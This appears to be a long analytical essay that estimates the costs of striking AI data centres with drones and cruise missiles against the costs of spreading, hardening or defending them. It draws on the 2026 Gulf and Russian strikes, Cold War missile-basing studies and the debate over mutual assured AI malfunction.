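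Yandex's account suggests a smaller loss. The site at Sasovo, which Ukraine hit on 8 October, housed two of the three supercomputers the company uses to train its AI models. Yandex said on 26 October that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported. The company has a reason to play down the damage. But if its account is accurate, the strike disabled the site without destroying its most valuable contents, and the main loss was time. The supercomputers were still offline when Yandex made the statement, 18 days after the attack.

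### From cloud halls to AI training sites

These cases are good evidence that an attacker with cheap drones can reach large commercial data centres, and that restoring a badly damaged one takes many months. They are weaker evidence about AI training sites.

AI sites are much bigger than ordinary data centres, some more than ten times the size. Help Net Security cites estimates of 295 megawatts for the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Abilene, Texas, and 751 for the Anthropic and Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Two of the sites struck in the Gulf lost service after direct hits, but that isn't enough to tell how many hits would stop a campus this large. No one has yet tried to stop one. Iran threatened a $30 billion site in the UAE, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, but did not attack it.

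Recovery would also be different. A cloud customer needs its data and some ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. The owner of a training site needs its chips. It would probably lose little of the training already done, because it can cheaply store copies of a half-trained model at other sites. But older data centres can't run the densest racks of AI chips without rebuilding, so an owner whose chips survived might still struggle to find somewhere to put them. Yandex could move its supercomputers, but they are small next to an American campus and use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

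AI training can also be more fragile than cloud services. AWS designs its zones to keep running when another fails, but a strike on one site can halt a training run at every site it uses. An attacker might then disable much more computing than the site contained, at least for a while.

If the $2.1 billion of chips and network equipment at a 100-megawatt site loses its value evenly over five years, six months of idleness alone costs about $210 million, even if every chip survives. That is seven times the price of the $30 million missile strike and 60 times that of the $3.5 million drone strike.

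### Paying to keep a site out of action

Repair times matter to the attacker's costs as well. The Cold War studies didn't have to consider them, because nobody was going to rebuild a destroyed silo during a nuclear war. Conventional wars can last for years, and the owner of a data centre can repair it. An attacker that wants a site to stay out of action may have to strike it again each time it reopens:

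cost of keeping a site out of action = strike cost per site × (length of the war ÷ repair time)

Suppose a war lasts two years and each strike costs $30 million. If repairs take six months, the attacker needs four strikes, for $120 million. If they take a year, it needs two, for $60 million. If the owner cannot rebuild before the war ends, one strike is enough. The published repair times don't settle which case is realistic for AI sites. Yandex's six months for deliveries would fit the first case, but AWS had not restored its Bahrain region after more than seven months and may take much longer. Cruise missiles also hit a Bahrain data centre again after the first drone attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed it was destroyed.

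Faster repairs are therefore worth money to a defender, as extra sites are. An owner that stored spare equipment and cut its repair time from a year to six months would double what the attacker has to spend on each site over a long war. In a war of only a few weeks, the owner would gain nothing.

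## Who pays less as the sites get smaller?

Whether splitting AI compute among more sites is worthwhile depends on how the cost of adding a site compares with the cost of striking it. Nobody appears to have published a cost-exchange ratio for AI compute, so the calculation below is original. Its construction and network prices come from Epoch AI, and its missile prices come mainly from US budget figures. The share of weapons that arrive, the number of hits needed per site and the cost of duplicated equipment are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the last two.

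### The formulas

Let S be the strike cost per site, v the value of chips and buildings per megawatt, T the owner's total megawatts, and N the number of equal sites that share them. Each site is worth vT ÷ N, so:

damage ratio = vT ÷ (N × S)

Doubling the number of sites halves the damage ratio. It reaches 1 when a site is worth exactly what it costs to strike, which gives a break-even size in megawatts:

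break-even site size = S ÷ v

Against smaller sites, the attacker spends more than it destroys. The race to add and cover sites depends on another quantity, C, which is what the owner pays to split the same chips over one more site, including any loss of training speed:

cost-exchange ratio = S ÷ C

The value of a site enters this last formula only through the chip time that splitting wastes. More expensive chips make every site a better target, but they barely affect which side can afford to keep going.

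For T and v, the calculation uses Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which has $240 billion of chips and buildings, or $24 million per megawatt and $10.4 billion for each of its 23 sites. Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a campus with 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware had cost $39.3 billion by October 2026, and one with 129 megawatts had cost $4.9 billion. Both cost about $38 million per megawatt of hardware, or roughly $29 million per megawatt if cooling power is also counted. Using $30 million instead of $24 million would raise every damage ratio below by a quarter.

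### What a missile costs now

The earlier working price of $2 million for a cruise missile now looks too low. The US Navy asked for $3.009 billion to buy 785 Tomahawks in its 2027 budget, or $3.8 million each, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026). *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives $3.6 million. JNS reports a lower CSIS figure of $2.6 million. Small orders cost more per missile. The 2026 budget included $257.6 million for 55, or $4.7 million each, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy requests $3 Billion for 785 Tomahawk missiles*.

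At $3.8 million each, the 15 missiles needed for a good chance of ten hits cost $57 million, and the 68 needed for fifty cost about $260 million.

Delivering a missile adds little to its cost if the ships are already in place. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* put the running cost of the American fleet around Iran at $15.4 million a day. The Navy fired more than 850 Tomahawks in the first four weeks, so assigning the fleet's entire running cost over that period to those missiles would add only about $500,000 to each. Most of that was not a marginal cost, since only $5.9 million of the $64.5 million that the fleet cost in its first 100 hours was outside the existing budget.

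The drone figures are better supported. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that some Gulf states claimed to intercept 80% to 90% of what Iran launched. The assumption that 20% of drones get through matches the lower claim. If only 10% got through, ten hits would take about 140 drones and cost $7 million instead of $3.5 million.

### What each strike destroys

The table divides the same 10 gigawatts among more and more sites. Both prices assume ten hits per site.

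| Sites | Size of each | Value of each | Damage ratio, drones ($3.5 million) | Damage ratio, cruise missiles ($57 million) | Cost of striking every site, drones / missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 MW | $240 billion | 69,000 | 4,200 | $3.5 million / $57 million |
| 23 | 435 MW | $10.4 billion | 3,000 | 180 | $80 million / $1.3 billion |
| 100 | 100 MW | $2.4 billion | 690 | 42 | $350 million / $5.7 billion |
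| 4,000 | 2.5 MW | $60 million | 17 | 1 | $14 billion / $230 billion |

The top row exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because ten hits are unlikely to stop a 10-gigawatt campus. Even if it took fifty, the missile strike would destroy assets worth about 900 times its cost.

The break-even site size is 2.4 megawatts against cruise missiles and 0.15 megawatts against drones. A 72-chip rack in Epoch AI's design uses about 0.2 megawatts, including its share of the cooling, so a neighbour with cheap drones destroys more value than it spends at any site with at least one full rack. Sites that small would also be far below the 82-megawatt minimum for the fibre ring.

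Sites well above the break-even size have already stopped working under drone attack. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones halted a Yandex data centre at Vladimir, which Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* puts at 40 to 50 megawatts, relying on a chain of reports that goes back to Telegram channels. Russia's Defence Ministry said it had shot down 479 drones that night over 16 regions. At $50,000 each, those would have cost Ukraine $24 million. So even if Ukraine had aimed all of them at Vladimir, it would have spent about a forty-fifth of what a site that size would be worth if AI chips filled it. (The real one ran mostly ordinary cloud services and was worth much less.)

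### What it costs to keep adding sites

Whether an owner can add sites faster than an attacker can afford to target them depends on what the owner counts as the cost of splitting compute across more sites.

| What the owner pays for | Cost per added site | Drones, ten hits | Cruise missiles, ten hits | Cruise missiles, fifty hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre and switches only | $18 million | 0.2 | 3.2 | 14 |
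| A 100 MW site, all splitting costs | $100 million | 0.04 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| A 435 MW site, all splitting costs | $260 million | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| One campus to 23 sites, losing 1% of output | $127 million | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| One campus to 23 sites, losing 5% of output | $563 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are for a company that starts with everything on one campus. If splitting wastes 5% of the output of $240 billion of equipment, the loss is $12 billion, or $545 million for each of the 22 sites added. Network costs raise this to $563 million. This average includes the threshold cost of the first split. The second or third row applies to a company that already trains across several sites, because it has incurred that cost.

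On these figures, an attacker close enough to use drones pays less than the owner in every row. Against a distant attacker using cruise missiles, the owner pays less at ten hits only if cable is the owner's only expense. At fifty hits, the owner of 100-megawatt sites pays much less than the attacker, and the owner of 435-megawatt sites breaks even.

If an owner had to split its compute across sites anyway to find enough power, C is close to zero and the ratio can be arbitrarily high, although the damage ratio is still 180 with 23 sites.

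### The inputs that change the winner

The baseline for the next table is a 100-megawatt site hit ten times by cruise missiles from ships the attacker already owns, which gives a ratio of 0.6. Each row changes only the listed assumption.

| Change | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|
| Missiles cost $2.6 million each | 0.4 |
| Missiles cost $4.8 million each | 0.7 |
| Chips and buildings cost $30 million per megawatt | 0.6 |
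| Construction costs as much as in Reno | 0.2 |
| The site does work that needs no exchange between sites | 0.9 |
| Duplicated equipment adds 1% to construction instead of 5% | 1.0 |
| Both of the last two | 2.1 |
| The site needs fifty hits | 2.6 |
| The attacker strikes four times in a two-year war | 2.3 |
| The attacker buys destroyers and fires each launch tube once | 4.5 |

Which side pays less depends on the number of hits and on the cost of duplicated equipment, which is the least certain of the owner's costs. Changing the missile price within the published range doesn't change the result.

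Two of the rows that favour the owner need qualifying. If the owner keeps repairing the site and the attacker has to strike four times, the attacker pays $230 million. But the owner pays for the repairs and loses about $210 million for every six months the chips are idle, so it loses more than the attacker. The destroyer ratio falls to about 1 if the ship fires ten loads over its life instead of one.

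Distance may also protect sites less than the table suggests. CSIS reports that American LUCAS drones, copies of Iran's Shahed, took off from at least one small warship in the war with Iran. A navy that could launch cheap drones near an enemy's coast would pay closer to a neighbour's price, at least for sites within the drones' range. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* notes that LUCAS is not yet in serial production.

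### Smaller sites may need fewer hits

The tables assume that every site needs the same number of hits whatever its size, which favours the owner. According to CSIS, American forces fired 13,629 strike munitions at more than 13,000 targets in Iran, or about one per target. Military targets are usually much smaller than a data-centre campus, but a campus split into small enough pieces would consist of targets like these.

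Suppose the strike cost has a fixed part, a, that the attacker pays for every site, and a part, b, that it pays for every megawatt:

cost of striking every site = (a × N) + (b × T)

Splitting raises only the first term because T stays the same. The cost-exchange ratio is then a ÷ C, which may be far below S ÷ C.

For example, an attacker needs 68 missiles to land the fifty hits required to destroy a 435-megawatt site. If the owner splits the site into two halves that require 25 hits each, the attacker needs 35 missiles per half, or 70 in all. The split costs the owner between $100 million and $260 million, while the two extra missiles cost the attacker about $8 million. The ratio of the attacker's added cost to the owner's is below 0.1, compared with 1.0 in the table for a site of the original size.

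Splitting compute across smaller sites would still raise the attacker's costs if each site needed its own reconnaissance or had its own air defences to get past. Nobody has published a figure for these fixed costs per site. The ratios in the tables are therefore upper limits for an attacker that can match the weapons to the size of the site.

The break-even size falls for the same reason. If one hit is enough to stop a very small site, two cruise missiles, which together cost under $8 million, have a 96% chance of stopping it. A site of only 0.3 megawatts is worth that much.

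### How much output does splitting waste?

Estimates of how much training speed an owner loses by splitting compute across sites vary more than those of any other input. Adding a 24th site over the fibre ring costs about $33 million in chip time. With DiLoCo, where sites exchange results rarely, the earlier formula implies that a 24th site would require about 1.5% more compute than one cluster. That is $2.3 billion on $150 billion of chips, which puts the ratio at 0.02 even against cruise missiles.

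Newer experiments suggest the formula is too pessimistic for large models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of several sizes. At most sizes, DiLoCo with two or more copies of the model gave slightly worse results. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the paper predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would do better than ordinary training above several billion parameters. Training runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this.

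*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over internet links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that the model matched single-site training on standard benchmarks. If this held for the largest models, an owner could save most of the chip time and the dedicated fibre, and an added site would cost mainly the duplicated equipment. But the model in Epoch AI's design has 72 trillion parameters, 6,000 times as many, and a good result with four sites is weak evidence for 23.

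Small sites may also cost more to run. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 gigawatt of hardware costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, with construction spread over its life. Its earlier estimate for a 100-megawatt data centre was $10.8 million. Size probably explains only a small part of the difference, since Epoch AI also changed the type of server and several prices between the two estimates. If size explained all of it, a 100-megawatt site would cost $230 million a year more than the same hardware on a large campus, about four times the cost of the $57 million missile strike.

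### Striking the largest sites first

Real sites vary in value, so an attacker that cannot afford to hit them all can start with the most valuable. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, striking the five largest sites would disable 31% of the total power, compared with 22% if all the sites had equal power. Disabling half the power would take nine strikes instead of twelve.

The sites that companies have built are far more uneven in size. At ten hits per site, an attacker could spend about $290 million to disable the five largest of the 99 on Epoch AI's list, which have 28% of the total power. If all 99 were the same size, disabling that much power would take strikes on 28 sites and $1.6 billion. To disable half of the total power, the attacker would need to strike at most 34 of the actual sites.

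Much of this advantage disappears if large campuses need more hits. At fifty hits each, striking the largest five would cost $1.3 billion, not much less than striking the 28 equal sites.

The uneven sizes matter more to an owner deciding where to put its next site. The cost-exchange ratio assumes that the attacker wants to cover every site. If a company with a 1,000-megawatt campus fills a new 100-megawatt site with chips from its smaller sites, the attacker's best single strike destroys as much as before. Moving the same number of chips out of the large campus instead would cost about the same and reduce that loss by a tenth.

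If a training run stops when any site drops out, the attacker can strike whichever of the 23 sites is closest or worst defended, rather than the largest. Chips worth $150 billion lose about $82 million of value a day if they last five years, so a one-day halt would cost the owner more than the $57 million the attacker spends on missiles. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, when a data centre fails in a run using Decoupled DiLoCo, the run loses only that data centre's contribution since the last exchange.

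### Why the shelter arithmetic doesn't carry over

The MX shelters had a favourable ratio because most were empty, so adding one cost less than half the price of a large Soviet warhead. The equivalent for AI would be a data centre without chips. At Epoch AI's construction prices, an empty 100-megawatt building costs about $900 million, so the ratio for a $57 million strike would be 0.06.

A decoy could be cheaper than a working building, but it would have to cost less than $57 million to be worth building against cruise missiles and less than $3.5 million against drones. It would also have to look like a real site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that cooling equipment makes large sites easy to identify, because owners can hardly hide the large chillers that keep the chips from overheating. Epoch AI also uses thermal images for some sites, so a convincing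 decoy might need to give off heat.

The missiles could also move between shelters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that most data centres sit above ground, are hard to conceal and cannot be moved when threatened, unlike the American bombers that left Britain in October 2026. After the strikes, Yandex removed the locations of its data centres in four Russian regions from its own maps, but Ukraine had already found three of them.

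As with the shelter plan, sites beyond the number an attacker can cover still go unattacked, at least while missiles are scarce. The 785 Tomahawks in the Navy's request could hit 52 sites ten times each, so an owner with 100 equal sites would keep 48 until the attacker bought more missiles. An owner with fewer than 52 would have no sites left over. But Soviet planners would have had to choose which shelters to leave alone without knowing what was in them, while an attacker can see which data centres are small and leave those.

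### How far the single-warhead argument goes

The case for Midgetman fits better, because it never depended on concealment, and splitting a company's chips also makes each target worth less. The investor Todd Stein makes a similar argument about power plants, refineries and data centres in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026). He says owners should count the likely cost of attacks as well as running costs, and that spreading capacity over several modular sites could be cheaper over a system's lifetime because it makes each site a less attractive target and limits the loss from any one strike.

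Stein gives no figures, but the numbers above allow a rough test. Moving from one campus to 23 sites costs up to about $12.4 billion, including the network. An attack that destroyed everything at one site would then cause a loss of $10.4 billion instead of $240 billion. The move would pay for itself if the chance of such an attack over the life of the equipment was above about 5%. An attacker who could strike all 23 sites for $1.3 billion, or for $80 million with drones, would eliminate that saving. So Stein's argument is strongest against saboteurs and others who can manage only one or two attacks.

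Splitting chips among sites is also much cheaper than splitting warheads among missiles was. Midgetman cost about four times as much per warhead as the MX on trains, whereas the 23-site cluster costs about 5% more than a single campus. But the owner would have to shrink sites to about 1 megawatt to match Midgetman on Hobson's attack price, the inverse of the damage ratio. When the attacker sent two warheads at each silo, the attack price was 0.2 for the MX and 2.1 for Midgetman. It is about 0.006 for the 23 AI sites struck with cruise missiles.

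An attack price above 1 also matters less for AI than it did for missiles. A country that used two warheads to destroy one came out relatively weaker, because it was using up the same kind of weapon it was trying to eliminate. An attacker that fires cruise missiles at data centres loses none of its own computing. It could spend more on missiles than the sites were worth and still gain on its rival in AI, provided it had missiles to spare and the rival could not strike the attacker's sites in return.

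## Is it cheaper to harden or defend a site than to add another?

On the figures above, moving some chips to an extra 100-megawatt site costs a company about $100 million, and a neighbour with drones can target that site for $3.5 million. The company could instead pay for a stronger building or for interceptors. After Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, Gulf officials floated underground sites and drone defences next to data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

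### Two interceptors or forty shelters

In the 1970s interceptors looked like a bad buy because MIRVs had made it cheaper to add warheads than to stop them. Soule and Davison thought the MX shelters might change this. The defender would know which shelters held missiles, so it could use its interceptors only against warheads falling on those shelters, a tactic planners called preferential defence.

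In their example, the United States hides two missiles among 40 shelters and the Soviets attack with 20 warheads that never fail. Half the shelters survive, and on average so does one missile. If the Soviets add 20 warheads, they can hit every shelter. To save one missile again, the United States could build 40 more shelters. Or it could buy two interceptors, each with a 50% chance of stopping a warhead, and fire them only at the two warheads heading for the missiles. On average they stop one of the two, which saves one missile. The other 38 warheads destroy empty shelters.

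At $2.6 million each, the 40 shelters would cost $104 million, so the interceptors are the better buy at any price below $52 million apiece. The example follows a simple rule:

warheads offset by one interceptor = chance of a hit × (shelters ÷ missiles)

Here that is 0.5 × 20, or ten warheads. It would have been about nine in the planned system, with 5,500 shelters and 310 missiles.

Soule and Davison concluded that against a massive Soviet build-up, defending the missiles might cost less than building thousands more shelters, and would take less land. GAO also said in *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile* (1980) that a low-altitude defence appeared to be "an economical way" to protect the MX if the Soviet threat grew beyond SALT II levels. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned mobile defences and limited each side to 100 interceptors.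 Soule and Davison thought the United States would probably not want to reopen that treaty while other limits still held down the number of Soviet warheads.

Bracken (1982) put more realistic numbers on the idea in *MX Missile Basing and ABM Defenses*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Short-range interceptors would cost $5 billion to develop, plus about $3 million to $4 million each. He assumed that the Soviets had 6,500 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying a silo or shelter, and that each interceptor had a 70% chance of stopping a warhead. The first row below is his, and the others are calculated from his formulas and prices.

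| Basing for 200 MX missiles | Cost | Warheads surviving, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 shelters, no interceptors | $30.5 billion | 268 |
| 2,000 silos, no interceptors | $23.7 billion | 13 |
| 2,000 silos, 800 interceptors | $31.7 billion | 970 |
| 10,100 shelters, no interceptors | $47 billion | 970 |

Interceptors save about $15 billion here, but only if the defender can tell where each warhead is going. Bracken also modeled 100 longer-range interceptors that worked above the atmosphere, where warheads are harder to tell apart. At the same cost of $32.1 billion, 1,468 American warheads survived if the defender could pick out the warheads heading for missiles, and 44 survived if it could not. The interceptors also had to stay hidden, or the Soviets could have destroyed them first. Bracken did not model an attack that concentrates on a few silos until their interceptors run out.

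### More silos, harder silos or defended ones

A RAND study, Spencer's *Uniformity Theorems in Missile Duels* (1971), had already compared adding silos, hardening them and defending them by what each would cost to leave 100 silos after an attack. Spencer assumed that a warhead had a 50% chance of destroying a plain silo and a 25% chance of destroying a hardened one, which cost 50% more. A silo with two interceptors cost 20% more than a plain one. The first two warheads each had a 10% chance of destroying it, and each later warhead had an 80% chance. The costs below are in units of one plain silo.

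| Attacking warheads | Plain silos | Harder silos | Silos with two interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 188 | 154 |
| 400 | 267 | 278 | 254 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 417 | 455 |

Adding plain silos is cheapest below about 120 warheads, interceptors are cheapest from there to about 680, and harder silos are cheapest above that. The prices are invented, so the exact crossing points mean little, but the order makes sense. Each warhead uses up an interceptor, while thick concrete still gives some protection against the tenth warhead. An owner facing thousands of cheap drones is near the bottom of this table. Spencer added that an owner recovers almost none of the money spent on a defence it outgrows, so it has to guess the size of the future attack before choosing.

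### What is left when every site is full

Every AI site holds chips, so the ratio of shelters to missiles in the earlier rule becomes 1. An interceptor with an 80% chance of a hit then offsets 0.8 of a weapon instead of nine warheads.

The defender can still hide which sites its interceptors cover. *Preferential Strategies* (Matheson, 1966) analyzes a case with four equal targets, five attacking weapons and five interceptors, assuming the weapons and interceptors never fail. If the defender spreads its interceptors as evenly as it can, the attacker's best plan destroys 1.75 targets on average. If the defender randomly varies the number at each target, leaving some with none, the average loss falls to 1.46.

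Bracken, Falk and Tai (1986), in *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size*, give the general formula. For m weapons and n interceptors per target, with m no larger than n:

share surviving if the allocation is secret = 1 − m ÷ (2n + 1)

If the attacker can see the interceptors, it picks its targets and sends each of them one more weapon than the interceptors can stop. The defender's best reply is to spread them evenly, which gives:

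share surviving if the attacker can see the allocation = 1 − m ÷ (n + 1)

With 1,000 targets, 6,000 interceptors and 3,000 weapons, 77% of the targets survive if the allocation is secret and 57% if it is not. Without secrecy, the defender would need 12,000 interceptors to save 77%. Secrecy therefore has the same effect as doubling the interceptors, which is far less than the factor of 18 that the empty shelters provided.

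A defender can lose even this by planning for the wrong attack. Suppose it has 3,000 interceptors for the 1,000 targets and expects 3,000 weapons. Its best plan puts no more than six interceptors at any target. An attacker that knows this can destroy every target by sending seven weapons to each, or 7,000 in total. A defender that had expected 7,000 weapons would have saved 23% of the targets. Bracken, Brooks and Falk (1987), in *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, looked for allocations that perform reasonably well across a range of attack sizes.

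The formulas also assume that all targets are equally valuable, but real data centres vary in value. An attacker would expect the largest campuses to have the most interceptors. It might also spot launchers in satellite images of the sites, unless the defender kept moving them. So in practice secrecy is probably worth less than a doubling.

### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Without empty sites to make each interceptor more valuable, interceptors are worth buying only if they are cheap enough relative to the weapons they stop. The prices below are rounded working figures in line with those widely reported up to 2025, and the hit probabilities are assumptions. The cost-exchange ratio here is the attacker's price for one more weapon divided by the defender's cost of stopping it.

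| Interceptor | Price | Chance of a hit | Ratio against a $50,000 drone | Ratio against a $3.8 million cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 80% | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Medium-range air-defence missile | $1 million | 80% | 0.04 | 3 |
| Guided rocket | $30,000 | 80% | 1.3 | – |
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | 50% | 5 | – |

The last two are built mainly for slow targets, so the table leaves out their ratio against cruise missiles. Medium-range missiles are good value against cruise missiles but very poor value against drones. An interceptor with an 80% chance of hitting a $50,000 drone has to cost less than $40,000 for the cost exchange to favour the defender.

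The attack on the UAE shows how much the choice of interceptor matters. Some of the 2,800 weapons were missiles, which need the expensive interceptors, but if all of them had been $50,000 drones, they would have cost Iran $140 million. Firing one Patriot at each would have cost $11.2 billion, and firing one guided rocket at each would have cost $84 million. Ukraine faced the same problem with Russia's drones, and in 2025 it turned to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, though these cannot replace Patriots against ballistic missiles.

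Even a good defence lets some weapons through. At the 80% to 90% interception rates that some Gulf states claimed, between 280 and 560 of the 2,800 would have arrived. The drones that reached the three Amazon data centres took down nearly 60 of the company's online services, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*.

A company or government could add a last line of defence at the site. Suppose the radar, launchers and crews cost $20 million and guided rockets stop 80% of the drones that national air defences miss. The share of drones that get through would fall from 20% to 4%. To be confident of ten hits, an attacker would need about 350 drones instead of 69, which adds $14 million to the cost of the strike. The defender would fire about 70 rockets, at a cost of $2.1 million.

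The cost-exchange ratio is then about 0.6 for the first raid, compared with 0.04 for splitting the chips over another site. If the attacker launches a second raid of the same size, the defender replaces only the rockets, and the ratio over both raids rises to 1.2. The $20 million is like the threshold cost of the shelters, except that an owner can spread it over several raids.

This result may not hold unless the defender stores enough rockets for the largest raid it expects, because once they run out every remaining drone gets through. The defender also has to defend all the sites an attacker might choose, or keep the attacker from knowing which ones are defended. Covering all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would cost $460 million before any rockets, a small addition to the $12.4 billion that moving from one campus to 23 sites could cost.

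Defence therefore gives an owner a reason to keep its chips together, since one set of radars and launchers can cover a larger campus for little more money. Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE would cost at least $250 billion. Even ten defences of this kind would add less than 0.1% to that. But a raid that got through a larger campus's defences could do far more damage.

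Cruise missiles are harder to plan for because the equipment to stop them costs more. Each cruise missile a battery stops costs the attacker $3.8 million and the defender $1.25 million. If a medium-range battery costs $100 million without its missiles, it pays for itself after stopping about 40. The cruise-missile strike priced earlier used only 15, so a battery that guards a single site would have to survive several strikes to break even. A battery that guards several sites, or a city as well, could break even sooner.

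### Putting the chips underground

Hardening a site is expensive. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites Larry Hall, who has a commercial interest in the subject because he owns a Kansas company that sells space in bunkers. He estimated that a new underground data centre in a nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground, and that one the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before energy, cooling and servers.

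Going underground would therefore add about $100 million to the cost of a building of that size, the same as the estimated cost of splitting chips over one more 100-megawatt site. A hundred megawatts of the densest racks is only about 500 racks, which could plausibly fit in such a building. If going underground doubled the construction cost of the whole 100-megawatt site, including power and cooling, it would add about $900 million.

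The benefit of burying a site depends on which weapon the attacker would otherwise use. If burial forced a neighbour to use cruise missiles instead of cheap drones, the cost of a strike would rise from $3.5 million to at least $57 million. The ratio would then be about 0.5 at the lower building cost and 0.06 at the higher one. Both favour the attacker, but less than the 0.04 for splitting does. Nobody has published enough to estimate the ratio for an attacker that would have used cruise missiles anyway.

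A buried site still needs some power and cooling equipment at the surface, because electricity has to come in and nearly all of it has to leave as heat. An attack could therefore shut down the site even if its chips survived. Jones notes that underground sites need advanced energy and cooling technology and are harder to maintain and expand.

A strike that destroyed a 100-megawatt site would cost its owner about $2.4 billion in chips and buildings. If the chips survived but sat idle for six months, the loss would be about $210 million plus repairs, and the damage ratio for a $57 million missile strike would drop from 42 to about 4. For a country that cannot easily buy more chips, protecting the ones it has may be the best argument for building underground.

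Some companies already run data centres in existing bunkers and mines. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof uses a former civil-defence bunker in Stockholm, and Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies an old mine and cools its computers with water from a fjord. Reuse can save a lot of money. The cheapest facility Hall's company had priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. But such sites are rare and seldom near a large power supply.

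Construction time may deter companies from building underground more than cost does. Hall estimated that an underground data centre takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three above ground. Few companies are building underground. John Bekisz, who works on data-centre security at the consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that protection against missiles had not been the top priority. Owners have mostly bought blast-proof windows, stronger doors, fences and vehicle barriers to protect against car bombs and smuggled explosives.

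## Would more sites deter a strike?

The calculations so far assume that the attacker wants to strike, but a government that could easily afford the missiles might still decide not to fire them. Strategists have argued since 2025 about when a government would strike, starting with a proposal that depends on data centres being easy to hit.

### A deterrent made of exposed data centres

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival states can stop each other from winning a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. They thought it already described relations between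 the leading powers, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. A rival could secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, fire missiles at the data centres.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the argument into four steps. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others. China would rather risk a war than let the United States do so. The United States would rather slow down its AI work, probably through an agreement, than fight China. Both countries therefore hold back. (They assume that the United States is ahead, but much of the logic would still apply if China were.)

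Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to put AI data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one could stay limited. A remote site is no harder to hit than one in a suburb, but an attack on it would kill fewer people, so a government might be more willing to order one.

Splitting compute over many sites works against the proposal. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of the proposal listed less centralised computing and hardened buildings among the changes that could weaken it. The defender suggested that states that valued the stability might agree to keep their compute concentrated and to disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing.

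The new proposal would leave data centres exposed to attack, much as McNamara's view left cities exposed. The Scowcroft Commission wanted the opposite for missiles. In the 1960s each side's cities were exposed and its missiles were protected, so neither side could gain by attacking. A country that split its compute among more sites to protect it might therefore look to its rival much as a country building missile defences had looked to the Soviet Union, and the rival might strike before the new sites were ready.

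### Why critics doubt the threat

Wildeford and Delaney list several things that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's own weapons survive to reply. AI progress has none of these features. It comes in small steps, so a government has no obvious place to draw a line. A rival can also misjudge how dangerous a system is, or not know it exists.

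They also doubt that sabotage would work for long. The owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over more sites or put it underground. The 2026 strikes provide some evidence for both views. AWS had still not restored its Bahrain region after seven months, but Yandex said it moved its training supercomputers to safer places within weeks.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. One side must communicate a clear line, and the other must believe that crossing it will bring a damaging response. MIRI concluded that the proposal does not meet these conditions in its current form.

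One reply to Wildeford and Delaney defends the deterrence proposal by suggesting a specific trigger, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. According to the reply, such an effort would probably take months, and rivals could notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage against any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

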